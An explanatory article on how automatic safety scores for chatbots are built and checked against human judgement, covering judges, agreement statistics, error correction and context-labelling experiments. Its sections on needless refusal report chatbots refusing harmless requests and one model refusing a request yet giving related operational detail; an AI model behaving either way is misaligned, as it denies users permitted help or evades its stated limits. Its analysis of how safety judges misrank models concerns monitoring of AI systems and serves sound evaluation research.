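# Automatic safety scores for chatbots that agree with human judgement in context

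## What a chatbot safety score measures and why context matters

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on large language models, systems that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. Chatbots can do harm by explaining how to commit a crime, encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts, or giving medical advice that is wrong for the person who asked. Developers want to know how often this happens before they release a model and each time they change it, but people can't read every reply from every version. Developers therefore compute a safety score, a number calculated automatically from a model's replies that should show how often or how badly the model behaves unsafely. The score is useful only if it agrees with human judgement of the same replies, and in particular if it ranks models as people would.

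Automatic safety testing of chatbots predates ChatGPT. ParlAI's *Safety Bench*, a toolkit that accompanied a 2021 paper by Emily Dinan and colleagues, required the developer to supply one function that took the dialogue so far and returned the chatbot's reply. Automatic tests then checked whether the chatbot produced offensive language and how it responded to offensive language from others. Human evaluation was a separate module, which the developer ran with paid workers.

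### From test prompts to one number

Today's scores are produced in much the same way, but with more automation. MLCommons, a nonprofit that builds shared tests for AI systems, described a complete example in *AILuminate* (2025). The test uses 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and defamation. Contractors wrote them in the voice of malicious or vulnerable users, some of whom ask directly while others give a cover story. Software sends each prompt to the chatbot and records the reply. An automatic rater then marks whether the reply violates a written standard, and the score is the percentage of replies that do.

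A chatbot's grade depends on how its score compares with a reference score, which comes from the two best-scoring small open models. Suppose 240 of a chatbot's 12,000 replies violate the standard, giving it a score of 2%. If the reference score is 1%, the chatbot has twice the reference rate, and its grade is "Fair", the second lowest of five. "Excellent" requires a rate of 0.1% or less, which is at most 12 bad replies out of 12,000. The AILuminate family has since grown to 59,624 test prompts and 109 benchmarked models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

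Nobody reads most of these replies. Human labels (the safety verdict of one rater, or of several combined) are used at two points. Before the test, three raters judged each prompt and reply in a sample against the standard, the majority verdict became the label, and MLCommons used the labels to train the automatic rater. After the test, people check a small share of the automatic verdicts. The score therefore relies on the assumption that the automatic rater judges the remaining replies as the human raters would have. The automatic rater also tends to miss what the human raters missed. AILuminate's raters saw one prompt and one reply, so their labels contain nothing about how a long conversation goes wrong, a limit that the paper acknowledges.

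Automatic raters are either safety classifiers or LLM judges. A safety classifier, such as the well-known Llama Guard or WildGuard, is a model trained on labelled examples to mark text as safe or unsafe. It typically produces a probability, and the developer chooses the cutoff above which a reply counts as unsafe. A lower cutoff catches more harmful replies but also flags more safe ones. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to rate the safety of another model's replies. Developers can change the judge's policy by rewriting the instructions, or add facts about the user, without collecting new labels. OpenAI used LLM judges to score GPT-5, including on conversations with many turns. AILuminate combines both kinds of rater in a panel, partly because a single off-the-shelf judge might be biased towards systems from its own developer.

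### Three kinds of context

Some replies, such as threats or slurs, are unsafe in any context. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the DiaSafety dataset, calls this utterance-level unsafety. It distinguishes this from context-sensitive unsafety, where a reply looks safe alone but is unsafe in context. Its example is the reply "I think so", which is harmless by itself but endorses racism when it answers a user who has just written that black people are all violent.

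Context here means the earlier turns of the conversation, which can show that a reply is safe or that it is harmful. "Yes, kill them all" reads like incitement on its own, but it is harmless if the user had asked about frozen programs on a laptop. The relevant turn is often much earlier in the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the conversation as a whole can. A rater who sees only the last exchange can judge such cases correctly only by luck.

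Context also includes the user's situation, which the conversation may never mention. "A handful of peanuts makes a good afternoon snack" is fine for most people but dangerous for someone with a peanut allergy. "Eat nothing until tomorrow afternoon" may be right for a patient whose surgeon has given the same instruction, even though it looks like encouragement of an eating disorder.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much context matters. They collected answers to health and money questions from three chatbots and had an LLM judge rate each answer twice on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a user with a specified profile. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user, but 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, who had several compounding problems such as debt, illness and isolation. For users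 with few vulnerabilities they scored 5 to 6, so the rating without context was slightly too harsh. The researchers did not validate the judge against a large set of human labels, so the size of the drop for highly vulnerable users is uncertain, but it occurred for all three chatbots and both subjects.

The gap did not close when Kempermann and her colleagues added up to five facts about the user to the question, as users might do themselves. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) instead used real conversations. A model compiled a profile from each user's earlier chats, and the judge then rated the new reply for that person. Even with a full profile, the right answer may be unclear. Child-safety specialists interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) stressed that the best reply depends on a young person's age, culture and circumstances. One warned that a reply containing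 the word "abuse", even if accurate, can make a young person stop talking.

The deployment setting is the product in which the chatbot runs, including its audience and purpose. "A dry white wine would go well with that" is suitable on a restaurant's website but not in a homework helper for ten-year-olds. A reply that gives only the usual dose of a common painkiller would break AILuminate's rule against medical advice without a disclaimer, but it is what a nurse using a hospital's reference tool wants. AILuminate partly allows for such differences by classing specialised advice and sexual content as "contextual hazards", which an organisation can leave out where they do not apply. The deployment setting also overlaps with the user's situation. Age, for example, is a fact about the user, but a children's app is designed for users of a known age range. OpenAI applies stricter limits on several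 topics to anyone it believes to be under 18, so the same reply can be acceptable for one ChatGPT user and not for another.

Context affects what a chatbot says as well as how its replies should be judged. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) ran simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. A test that leaves out context can therefore collect replies that the chatbot would not give in real use and judge them by the wrong standard.

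### Missed harm and needless refusal

An automatic rater can pass an unsafe reply (a false negative) or flag a safe one (a false positive), and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared several automated judges on some 35,500 replies to Chinese safety questions. It found that none was best on every measure and that catching unsafe replies was in tension with avoiding false alarms. MLCommons chose to keep false negatives low and accept many false positives. Anthropic also grades strictly. In its September 2026 tests of its model Claude Fable 5.1, many of the replies counted as failures actively discouraged drug use, but the grader flagged them for their practical detail.

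Those are the rater's errors. The chatbot can also fail in a second way, by refusing a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about the programming language Python that is worded like a violent one. When developers train a model to reject more harmful requests, it tends to reject more harmless requests like this one too.

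A score based only on harmful prompts can't detect needless refusal, and it rewards chatbots that refuse everything. A chatbot that answered "I can't help with that" to all 12,000 AILuminate prompts would have a 0% violation rate and be graded "Excellent". It would also be useless, for example to a parent asking what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach. The usual remedy is to add safe prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest, a widely used collection, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) analyses needless refusal and harmful compliance together across several benchmarks.

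Counting refusals is no substitute for judging harm. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) labels refusal and harm separately, because a reply that does not refuse has not necessarily complied. Conversely, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes refused the explicit request and then gave closely related operational detail.

Anthropic tested its models without a system prompt and again with the system prompt of claude.ai, the standing instructions that precede every conversation on its consumer site.

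| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests, bare | Refusals of harmless requests, bare | Harmless replies to harmful requests, claude.ai | Refusals of harmless requests, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |

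Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 is the worst of the four models on harmful requests and the best on harmless ones. With it, Fable 5.1 ties with Fable 5 for best on harmful requests and still refuses the fewest harmless ones. Which model is "safest" therefore depends on the deployment setting and on how many needless refusals are acceptable to prevent one harmful reply. Measurement can't settle that trade-off, because it is a value judgement. The judgement is unnecessary only when one model is better on both counts, as OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra compared with its predecessors.

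### Three ways to agree with people

"The score agrees with human judgement" can mean that the automatic judge gives the same verdict as people on single replies, that it gives the same estimate of how often a model is unsafe, or that it ranks models in the same order. These are different properties, though people often treat them as one. In an invented example, human raters read 100 replies from each of two chatbots, Alder and Birch, and mark 10 of Alder's and 14 of Birch's as unsafe. One automatic judge misses half of each chatbot's unsafe replies and makes no other mistakes. It counts 5 and 7, which halves both rates but keeps the order right. A second judge misses 5 of Birch's unsafe replies and makes no other mistakes. It counts 10 and 9, so it wrongly ranks Birch as safer, even though it agrees with the human raters on 97.5% of all replies and the first judge agrees on 94%.

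The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the score is used. An operator who wants to block individual bad replies needs correct verdicts on single replies. Someone forecasting harm needs an accurate rate, which requires prompts that resemble real traffic. In one such forecast, OpenAI estimated from the observed distribution of conversations that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not break the harassment policy, so about one in 2,100 would. The scores in the Astra system card allow comparison between models, but OpenAI built those tests from difficult cases and warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

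In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish agreement on single items from bias in an estimated rate. In their experiment on toxic comments, the judge selected using the usual agreement checks performed 34% worse than the one selected using a method that allows for items with more than one reasonable verdict.

A judge that makes many errors can still rank chatbots correctly, provided it errs in the same way for every model. Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, whichever chatbot wrote them. A chatbot whose true unsafe rate is 10% then scores 12.5%, and one at 30% scores 27.5%, so the order is correct even though both scores are wrong. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that having the same error rates for every model is enough to recover the order when verdicts have two levels.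 It is not enough with three or more levels, because the result then depends on which levels the judge confuses and how many of each model's replies fall into them.

Random mistakes also do limited damage. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) flipped its judge's verdicts at random in 1,000 simulations, and the ranking of models hardly changed. The paper adds that this does not rule out systematic bias, which is more worrying because real judges do tend to err in one direction. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), an LLM judge matched human labels on 93% of 200 replies, but in 13 of its 14 errors it missed harm. The paper concludes that this bias narrows the measured gap between a more harmful model and a less harmful one.

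Agreement on single verdicts and agreement on the ranking of systems can also differ in practice. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human votes on nine systems. The judges agreed poorly with people on single verdicts, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.217. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. Two of the judges disagreed with people on the order of only 2 of the 36 possible pairs of systems, while another got 15 wrong, which is not much better than chance. The votes came from head-to-head contests between replies rather than safety ratings, so the figures apply only loosely to safety scores.

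## How agreement between a score and human judgement is calculated

When a judge and a person each mark a reply as safe or unsafe, there are four possible outcomes: agreement that it is unsafe, agreement that it is safe, a false positive and a false negative. Measures of agreement on yes/no verdicts reduce the counts of these outcomes to one number, which always loses some information. The loss is worst when unsafe replies are rare, as they usually are for a released chatbot.

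### Agreement on single replies

Percentage agreement is the share of replies on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. If people label 4% of a chatbot's replies unsafe, a judge that calls every reply safe agrees with them 96% of the time but misses all the unsafe ones.

Real judges show a milder version of the same problem. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) tested two judges on 1,000 labelled replies, 83 of them violations. One judge caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable replies. The other caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second judge has the higher percentage agreement, 90% to 85%, although it missed almost twice as many violations. Acceptable replies outnumbered violations by eleven to one, so percentage agreement mostly reflected how each judge treated acceptable replies.

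Cohen's kappa allows for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each kept its own rate of "unsafe" verdicts but assigned them at random. *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, gives the counts for two LLM judges that marked the same 9,874 checklist items as pass or fail. They agreed on 9,159 items, or 92.76%. One judge passed 82.1% of the items and the other 88.0%, so by chance they would both pass about 72.3% and both fail about 2.1%, for a chance agreement of 74.4%. Kappa is (0.9276 − 0.7443) / (1 − 0.7443), or 0.717.

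The judge that calls everything safe gets a kappa of 0, which reflects its usefulness much better than its 96% raw agreement. But kappa also depends on how common unsafe replies are. Take a judge that catches 80% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 6% of safe ones. Its kappa is 0.74 if half the replies in the test set are unsafe, 0.46 if 4% are, and 0.19 if 1% are, even though its error rates are the same in all three cases. A kappa from a test set full of harmful replies therefore can't be compared with one from ordinary traffic. Collot and colleagues reject kappa as a way to choose a judge partly for this reason.

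The gap between percentage agreement and kappa also varies a lot between benchmarks. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the reference labels on 84.9% of MT-Bench items with ties left out, and its kappa was 0.511. On RewardBench, its agreement was 95.6% and its kappa was 0.898.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

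Alpha works with any number of raters, including raters who skipped some items. It also works with graded scales, where it can count large disagreements more heavily. If the weights are squared distances, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. With two raters, yes/no labels and many items, alpha is almost the same as kappa (0.506 against 0.511 in the MT-Bench case), so it also falls when unsafe replies are rare. Alpha for a whole panel measures how well the group agrees, so if the judge is a member of the panel, alpha doesn't show whether the disagreement comes from the judge or from one of the people.

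The intraclass correlation is for numerical ratings, such as harm on a seven-point scale. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies:

ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + remaining variance)

A common version of the ICC, which measures "consistency", leaves out the variance between raters. A judge that rates every reply exactly one point harsher than people do would therefore get an ICC of 1. The ICC also falls when the replies vary less, even if the raters are the same. If the remaining variance is 0.25 and raters are equally strict, a set of replies with a variance of 1 gives an ICC of 0.8. A set in which nearly every reply is safe might have a variance of 0.1, and the ICC would then be 0.29. Researchers may also report the ICC for the average of several raters, which is higher. An ICC of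 0.5 for one rater becomes 0.75 for the average of three.

Collot and colleagues recommend Youden's J, which is the detection rate (the share of unsafe replies that the judge flags) minus the false positive rate (the share of safe replies that it flags). J doesn't change when unsafe replies become rarer. If the judge has the same error rates on two models, the gap it measures between their shares of unsafe replies is the true gap multiplied by J. The judge that caught 63 violations has a J of 0.61, so it would shrink a true gap of 10 points to about 6. The other judge has a J of 0.49. In 75% of 100,000 simulated cases, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy (J rescaled to run from 0 to 1) was also the one that ranked models best. The judge with the highest percentage agreement ranked them best in 68% of cases. All of this assumes that error rates are the same for every model, as Collot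 and colleagues acknowledge.

### Agreement on the order of models

Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same models. Kendall's tau takes every pair of models and computes

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

so that 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the two judges that ordered only 2 of the 36 pairs wrongly had a tau of 0.889. The median over all the judges was 0.667, which means six wrong pairs and falls short of the 0.8 that the study had set in advance as the mark of a stable ranking.

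Tau is weak evidence when there are few models. A judge that guesses the ranking of three models has a one in six chance of a perfect score. Even the nine systems in that study were too few to show what kind of errors a judge makes, because random disagreement with the human votes could alone have produced the observed tau for each of the five judges. The researchers found systematic preferences only when they looked at which providers' systems each judge favoured. Three of the five favoured their own provider's systems.

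Rank correlation also ignores the size of gaps. Swapping two nearly tied models lowers the correlation as much as swapping a good one with a dangerous one, if both pairs are adjacent in the ranking. A metric can rank two systems in the same order as people do but greatly exaggerate the gap between them, as *Favi-Score* (2024) found in one case among machine translation systems. A judge can also misrank a whole class of systems. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), LLM judges placed every search system built on a language model above a group of systems that ranked higher under human labels.

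### How a judge that agrees with people can reverse the order

One of the judges of Alder and Birch ranked them wrongly because it missed harm only in Birch's replies. False alarms can reverse an order too. In a second invented example, model A is truly unsafe in 4% of replies and model B in 6%, where "truly" means according to people. The judge catches 80% of unsafe replies from both models. However, it wrongly flags 6% of A's safe replies and only 2% of B's, perhaps because A tends to discuss a danger in detail before advising against it. With 10,000 replies from each model, the counts are these:

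| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 400 | 600 |
| Unsafe and flagged | 320 | 480 |
| Unsafe and missed | 80 | 120 |
| Safe replies | 9,600 | 9,400 |
| Safe but flagged | 576 | 188 |
| Safe and passed | 9,024 | 9,212 |
| **Safety score (all flagged replies)** | **8.96%** | **6.68%** |
| Percentage agreement | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Youden's J | 0.74 | 0.78 |

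The judge wrongly scores A as more dangerous than B. A's score includes 576 safe replies flagged by mistake and only 320 harmful replies flagged correctly. Because 96% of A's replies are safe, each extra percentage point on the false positive rate adds 0.96 points to A's score, while an extra point on the detection rate adds only 0.04. A small difference between the models' false positive rates can therefore outweigh a real difference in harm. With B's false positive rate at 2%, the judge ranks the two models in the wrong order once A's rate rises above about 3.6%.

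None of the usual measures would have shown a problem. Pooling the replies, as is common, would give the judge 95.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.60. J is higher for both models than for either judge that Collot and colleagues compared. Collecting more replies wouldn't help either, because the scores would only converge more closely on 8.96% and 6.68%.

A more useful check computes the judge's error separately for each model. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) proposes this for machine translation. It converts each system's automatic score to the human scale, measures its error, and reports the range of errors across systems. Here the judge overstates A's unsafe rate by 4.96 points and B's by 0.68, a range of 4.28 points. That is more than twice the true gap between the models, so the judge's ranking of them can't be trusted. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports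 that safety judges' accuracy changes with the model they judge, so unequal errors are a realistic concern.

### Correcting the score

If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Flagged replies come from two sources, unsafe replies that the judge detects and safe replies that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = detection rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

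Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = false positive rate + (detection rate − false positive rate) × true rate

and therefore

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

For model A, the corrected rate is (8.96 − 6) / (80 − 6) = 2.96 / 74, which is 4%. For model B, it is (6.68 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 4.68 / 78, which is 6%. The correction recovers both true rates and their correct order, with model B's rate higher than model A's.

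Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and added a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the error rates and the flagged rate. They found that raw judge verdicts can rank models differently from human votes, and that the correction brings the ranking closer to the human one.

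The error rates have to come from human labels, and in this example each model's rates have to come from labels on its own replies. Suppose a developer labels only A's replies and uses A's error rates for both models. A's corrected rate is still 4%, but B's becomes (6.68 − 6) / 74, or 0.9%. B now looks more than four times as safe as A, when it is actually less safe. Pooling the two models' labels also makes B look safer. The average false positive rate is 4.02%, which gives corrected rates of 6.5% for A and 3.5% for B. That 3-point gap is wider than the 2.3-point gap between the raw scores, which also wrongly favoured B.

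*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows a judge reversing the ranking of two real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38), and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% confidence interval 19 to 49). The test measured correctness, but the same algebra applies to safety. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, before trusting a comparison. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise advises checking every pairing of judge and model against true labels.

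The formula also fails when the judge is poor. It divides by J, so a J near zero magnifies small errors in the other quantities. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic check on a customer-facing agent that flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With a flagged rate of zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative, so the formula cannot account for the missed defects.

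### Combining few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels in a different way. It measures how far the judge's average is off, without estimating the two error rates separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for scientists who have a great many machine predictions and only a few expensive measurements. For a safety score, the estimate is

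true rate ≈ flagged rate on all replies − (flagged rate on labelled replies − human unsafe rate on labelled replies)

Suppose people label 2,500 randomly chosen replies from model A and find 112 unsafe, or 4.48%. The judge flags 234 of the same replies, or 9.36%, so it overstates the rate by 4.88 points. On the full set of replies it flags 8.96%. The estimate is therefore 8.96 − 4.88, or 4.08%, which is closer to the true 4% than the 4.48% from human labels alone. The estimate improves because the judge flagged a higher share of the labelled sample than of the full set, which shows that the sample was slightly worse than usual.

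The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. Its precision is another matter. The confidence interval depends mainly on how much the judge's errors vary from reply to reply, and a judge with many false alarms adds a lot of noise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Their formulas give the following 95% margins of error for models A and B, with 2,500 human labels for each model and a practically unlimited number of judge verdicts:

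| Method | Model A (true rate 4%) | Model B (true rate 6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.77 points | ±0.93 points |
| Error-correction formula | ±1.30 points | ±0.84 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | ±0.99 points | ±0.69 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with tuned weight | ±0.66 points | ±0.62 points |

For model A, the error-correction formula and the original version of prediction-powered inference both give less precise estimates than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight. A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is about 0.35 for A and 0.71 for B. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, so tuning affects only the precision. Chen and colleagues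 show that, for yes/no labels and large samples, the tuned version is as precise as any method can be with the same data.

The tuned method gives a real but modest gain, equivalent to labelling about 3,400 replies for A and 5,600 for B instead of 2,500. Lee and colleagues also found limited benefit from the error-correction formula. It improves on human labels alone most easily when about half of the replies are positive, which is far from typical in safety testing. None of the seven judges they tested on human preference votes was accurate enough for the formula to improve on human labels alone.

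Prediction-powered inference needs labelled replies that are a random sample of the replies being scored. Suppose a developer instead labels a special collection of A's replies in which 20% are unsafe, and the judge makes errors there at its usual rates. The judge flags 20.8% of that collection, so it appears to overstate the unsafe share by only 0.8 points. Subtracting 0.8 points from 8.96% gives 8.16%, about double the true 4%. The error-correction formula would still give 4%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it when the share of unsafe replies differs between the two sets. But the formula works only if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets, and they may differ if the special collection consists of unusually hard cases. A random sample of each model's own replies is the safest choice for either method. *Best Practice*, guidance from a group of government evaluators called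 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls for human validation on a representative sample and suggests prediction-powered inference, though it mainly concerns tests of capability.

### The human ceiling and its trap

Human raters don't always agree with one another, so it seems unfair to demand that a judge agree with them perfectly. The agreement they reach among themselves is called the human ceiling. The best-known comparison of a judge with this ceiling comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). According to the summary in *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two human evaluators agreed with each other.

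A judge can reach or exceed the human ceiling without being as good as a person, because the ceiling measures how noisy people are, and a judge can be less noisy than people but more biased. Suppose each human rater mislabels 8% of replies at random, whichever model wrote them. Two raters then agree 85.3% of the time (both right on 84.6% and both wrong on 0.6%). The judge from the worked example agrees with a single rater on 86.5% of model A's replies and 89.4% of model B's. Both rates are above the human ceiling, but the judge still ranks the models in the wrong order.

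Despite their random mistakes, the human raters rank A and B correctly. With enough replies, one rater's labels would put A at 11.4% unsafe and B at 13.0%. Both rates are too high because raters mislabel many safe replies as "unsafe", but these mistakes affect A and B alike. Adding more raters and taking a majority vote would bring the rates closer to the truth, while running the judge on more replies would not.

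*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* compared judges with human votes on 23 pairs of systems. Two of the judges needed only 25 verdicts to settle on the same winner as the human votes for 22 of the pairs, while for eight pairs it took 50 or more human votes to settle on that winner. Those two judges were steadier than individual voters and mostly unbiased. Another judge failed to settle on the human winner for 16 of the pairs at any sample size tested.

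### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with human raters into a formal test with a yes/no answer. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items that several of them have labelled. For safety labels it works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater. On each reply, count how many of the remaining raters agree with the judge and how many agree with the rater left out.
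2. Compute the share of replies on which the judge does at least as well as that rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a penalty from the rater's share, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly larger than the reduced share. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
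5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting it. One dataset, which is close to safety scoring, contains four experts' ratings of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each beat three of the four experts, and the other four models failed. Results varied widely between the ten qualities that the experts rated. All the models passed on whether a reply was sensitive, but on four of the ten, none did. Those four tended to require emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

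The test is stricter than simply comparing a score with the human ceiling, because it requires statistical evidence. Sloppy human labels are also less likely to help a judge pass, since frequent disagreement between raters makes the results noisy. But the test still defines quality as closeness to the other raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge by this standard always reproduces the majority vote. If most raters overlook the same kind of harm, a judge that flags it will score lower.

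The test also works poorly when harm is rare. Suppose four of 100 replies are unsafe and three raters label all of them correctly. A judge that calls everything safe ties with each rater on 96 replies and loses on four. That shortfall of 0.04 is well below even the smallest penalty, 0.1, so the judge passes against all three raters. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which a safety team would need. The biased judge from the worked example would probably pass too. If three raters each mislabel 8% of replies at random, the judge should usually beat most of them on 100 replies from either model, since it makes fewer mistakes than they do. A judge can therefore pass as a substitute for a human rater even if its errors affect one model more than another.

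In many labelling projects, different people label different items, so it is difficult to leave out one rater at a time. *AltRA-Test* (2026) works without shared raters. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the automatic judge's label, and checks whether the mixed labels agree with each other about as well as the all-human labels do. About 100 items are often enough, and language models passed the test in roughly half of the real cases tried.

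## Labelling experiments that vary the context

If context matters to a safety judgement, people who see the context should label the same material differently from people who don't. Researchers first tested this on internet comments, before chatbots were in wide use. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. Three people in each group judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone away. For example, "Great argument!" is hard to judge without knowing that it answers an insult.

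The group without context labelled 11 comments toxic, and the group with context labelled 16. The groups disagreed on 13 comments, nine that only the group with context labelled toxic and four that only the group without context did. The study did not compare two groups that both lacked context, so some of the 13 differences may be ordinary disagreement between small groups of raters. In a larger sample, workers with context also labelled more comments toxic, 1.5% of 10,000 compared with 0.6% of another 10,000 for workers without context.

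When Pavlopoulos and colleagues displayed all the earlier comments in a trial run, workers tended to ignore them. The researchers then showed only the previous comment and asked whether it was less, more or equally toxic compared with the one being labelled, which forced workers to read it.

Classifiers gained nothing from seeing the previous comment, probably because so few labels depended on it. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) found that Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, made larger errors on posts whose labels depended more on context, even when it also received the previous post. The paper's likely explanation is that Perspective was trained on labels from people who had not seen the context. Because context-sensitive cases are rare, a random sample of ordinary text contains too few of them to show whether an automatic rater handles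 them.

### CASE-Bench

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 450 harmful-looking queries with two written contexts, one intended to make an answer safe and one intended to make it unsafe, for a total of 900 items.

CASE-Bench took its queries from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether chatbots refuse unsafe requests. SORRY-Bench's annotators decided only whether a reply complied with the request or refused it. Six of them labelled the same 100 replies and reached a very high average Cohen's kappa of about 0.9. Their task was easy because SORRY-Bench had already classed the requests as unsafe, whereas CASE-Bench asked people to judge for themselves whether the requests were unsafe.

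The contexts follow contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Its central idea, as Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues summarise it in *Can LLMs keep a secret?*, is that privacy consists of appropriate flows of information, and that a flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its context. The theory describes a flow with five parameters:

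- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, or the person whom the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, or the rule under which the information passes

A hospital (sender) may give researchers (recipient) anonymised records (type) of its patients (subject) if the patients consent (transmission principle). Giving the same records to an insurer could breach the patients' privacy. *Context Reasoner* (2025) formalises the theory and extends it from privacy to safety. A flow complies with a context if, for every combination of subject, sender, recipient and information type in the flow, at least one of the context's transmission principles permits it.

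In an invented example, two users ask chatbots for the same instructions for opening a car door without the key. In the safe context, the sender is a breakdown company's chatbot, the recipient is one of the company's mechanics, and the rule is that mechanics may use the instructions only after a customer has proved ownership. In the unsafe context, a public chatbot answers an anonymous user who has said that the car belongs to a neighbour.

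Some scholars of contextual integrity object to loose uses of the theory in AI research. PrivaCI's *CI Washing Bingo* lists four tenets that a faithful application needs. Describing an information flow by its five parameters is only one of them, and another is a procedure for assessing whether the norms themselves are justified. CASE-Bench uses the theory mainly to give its contexts a consistent format, and takes its verdicts from a majority of crowdworkers. That is enough to test whether people respond to context, but it does not establish that the majority is right about, say, what a pharmacist may ask.

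About 21 people judged each item, giving roughly 18,900 verdicts in total. Sun and colleagues chose the number by power analysis, which calculates how many people an experiment needs to be likely to detect a difference of a given size. By the standard formula, 21 people per context give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% calling a query safe in one context and 70% in the other, at the 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 40% and 60% would take about 95 people per context. With three raters, as in many safety datasets, only an extreme change would stand out on a single item.

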